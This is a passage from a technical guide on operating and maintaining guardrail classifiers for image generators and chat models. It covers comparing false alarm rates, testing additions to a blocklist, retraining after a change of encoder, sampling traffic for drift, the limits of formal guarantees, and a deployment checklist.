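| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

The two systems are almost equally safe, except on FLUX.2-klein, where InGuard leads by 1.6 points. InGuard's main advantage is that it disturbs 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests.

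The InGuard team says that the comparison covers complete systems, not classifiers at matched thresholds, and doesn't isolate each component's contribution. The thresholds could matter a great deal, because the external guardrail refuses prompts from pornography grade 3 and gore grade 2, whereas InGuard tries to alter many of these. By itself, mE5 wrongly flags 8.0% of benign prompts, which probably explains most of the external system's disturbance. A fairer comparison would give the external system InGuard's refusal thresholds and leave the milder prompts to its image filter. The external system would then generate more images that it has to discard, but it might disturb far fewer users.

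The disturbance figures also leave out prompts labelled risky that would have given safe pictures. If InGuard refuses a request for a gloomy forest because its label is gore grade 3, the refusal counts towards the safety rate, as every refusal does, but not as a disturbance.

### Adding a concept to the blocklist

Latent Guard can use a new concept without retraining, but the operator should test each addition before it goes live:

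1. Write the concept as a short phrase and compute its embedding with the existing encoder and layer.
2. Run the guard with and without the concept on a stored set of harmless prompts, including some that use the same words innocently. If it flags 100 of 10,000 prompts before and 130 after, the concept adds 0.3 percentage points of false alarms.
3. Read the 30 new refusals. If most have one cause, try a narrower phrase.
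4. Test the concept on harmful prompts that contain it, including synonyms and the languages that users write in.
5. If false alarms are still too high, drop the concept or reset the threshold. A looser threshold also makes the guard less sensitive to every other concept, so repeat the harmful tests for the whole list.
6. Save the old list and threshold so that staff can restore them quickly.

If step 2 gives no new flags in 3,000 prompts, the true increase is probably below 0.1 points.

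### Changing the text encoder

When the text encoder changes, the operator retrains Latent Guard's layer, recomputes all the concept embeddings and resets the threshold. The adversarial test strings also need replacing, because strings optimised against the old encoder may not work against the new one. If only the diffusion model changes, the operator can keep the layer. InGuard needs more work in that case, because its detector learns from the states of one image model.

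In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend retraining embedding classifiers at every model update. When they added artificial noise to the embeddings of online comments, a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence wouldn't have revealed the failure.

The paper describes the noise as about 2% of the embedding's length, but its formula for random noise gives about 60%. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, and the embedding has a length of 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about small updates.

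Real model updates mostly miscalibrate the guard's threshold, as Shire and Kim found with language models. Besides the sharp rises in false alarms described earlier, they found one update that made a guard too permissive. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts caught at the old threshold fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. False alarms also fell, so an operator who watched only for user complaints could easily miss the problem.

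### Sampling real traffic for drift

Users' requests also change while the model stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a maintenance procedure for this on Llama Guard 3, a chat classifier. Two small probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate how likely its verdict is to be wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other "unsafe" ones, and the system reverses a verdict that is probably wrong. If doubtful verdicts become more common, an alarm starts these steps:

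1. Label 300 recent examples and refit the probes.
2. Test the new probes on 300 other examples. Accept them if neither recall nor the false positive rate is more than five points worse than before the drift.
3. If they fail, label another 300 and try again, up to four times in total.
4. If they still fail, retrain the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by gradually adding a kind of harm that the probes hadn't seen. The procedure resolved 79 of 100 such episodes without retraining the classifier, using a median of 600 labels.

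Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates improved recall on held-out data, and the median change across all 79 was 1.4 points. The recall measured in step 2 had a standard error of three to seven points, so some updates may have passed by chance. In a separate detection test, the new harm typically made up 11.5% of traffic before the alarm went off. A real attack could do a lot of damage while staying well below that share.

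An operator therefore also needs to sample prompts regularly, whether or not an alarm goes off. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 1,000 random prompts contain only about ten harmful ones, so it helps to sample more heavily near the threshold. For example, staff could label 300 flagged prompts, 300 just below the threshold, and 400 of the 95,000 that scored well below it. Two harmful prompts among those 400 would suggest about 475 misses in that group, but the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 1,700.

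The later layers also make it easy to spot prompts that Latent Guard may have missed, because any picture the image filter blocks came from a prompt that passed Latent Guard. Counting these cases each week and having a person read some of the prompts would reveal new slang or missing concepts. It wouldn't reveal harms that both layers miss, so the random sample is still necessary.

### What a formal guarantee covers

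Testing can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a classifier flags every point in a harmful region of its latent space. The region is a box around the internal vectors of known harmful prompts, taken just before the classifier's final step. That step multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The lowest sum in the box is:

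lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢ × lowerᵢ, wᵢ × upperᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the weight of coordinate i, lowerᵢ and upperᵢ are the sides of the box, and b is the constant. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3, and the second runs from 0 to 1. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the whole box passes at a threshold of 0.5. If one more harmful prompt stretches the second coordinate's range to 3, the lowest sum falls to −1, the score is 0.27, and the proof fails. The proof can fail this way even if no real prompt lies near the corner with the lowest sum.

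The team trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic prompts. Neither a single large box nor a set of smaller ones passed for any classifier. Ordinary testing would have revealed much of this, because some prompts inside the boxes scored far below the thresholds. The lowest score for Llama was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80.

A second method fits bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculates the share of each distribution above the threshold. The table compares this calculated share with the share of 100 harmful test prompts that each classifier caught.

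| Classifier | Fitted distribution above threshold | Test prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% |

The calculated coverage ranks the classifiers differently from the test, so it is a poor substitute for measured recall. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

Even a successful proof would apply only to vectors inside the region. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of new harmful prompts. The proof also doesn't cover the encoder, which determines where a new prompt is embedded. The encoder is the harder problem for Latent Guard too. By definition, Latent Guard blocks every embedding within the threshold distance of a concept, but nothing guarantees that a harmful prompt's embedding will be that close.

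### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer could approve a deployment if the answer to each question is yes:

1. Has a named person read every concept on the blocklist and compared the list with the written policy?
2. Did the operator train the layer on newly generated data, using the exact text encoder now in service?
3. Does the whole system, with every layer on, stay within the agreed false alarm rate on recent harmless requests?
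4. Do the harmful tests include synonyms, all supported languages, unlisted harms and adversarial strings made for this encoder?
5. Does the test report count refusals, altered pictures and safe pictures separately?
6. Did the operator measure the total delay per request, including any repeated text encoding?
7. Can staff add a concept, test it for false alarms and restore the old list within a day?
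8. Does a change of encoder stop the release until someone has retrained the layer and reset the threshold?
9. Do staff label a sample of allowed prompts on a fixed schedule, with a written rule for when to retrain?
10. If the operator cites a formal guarantee, does it specify the region, the threshold and the share of new harmful prompts that fall inside?
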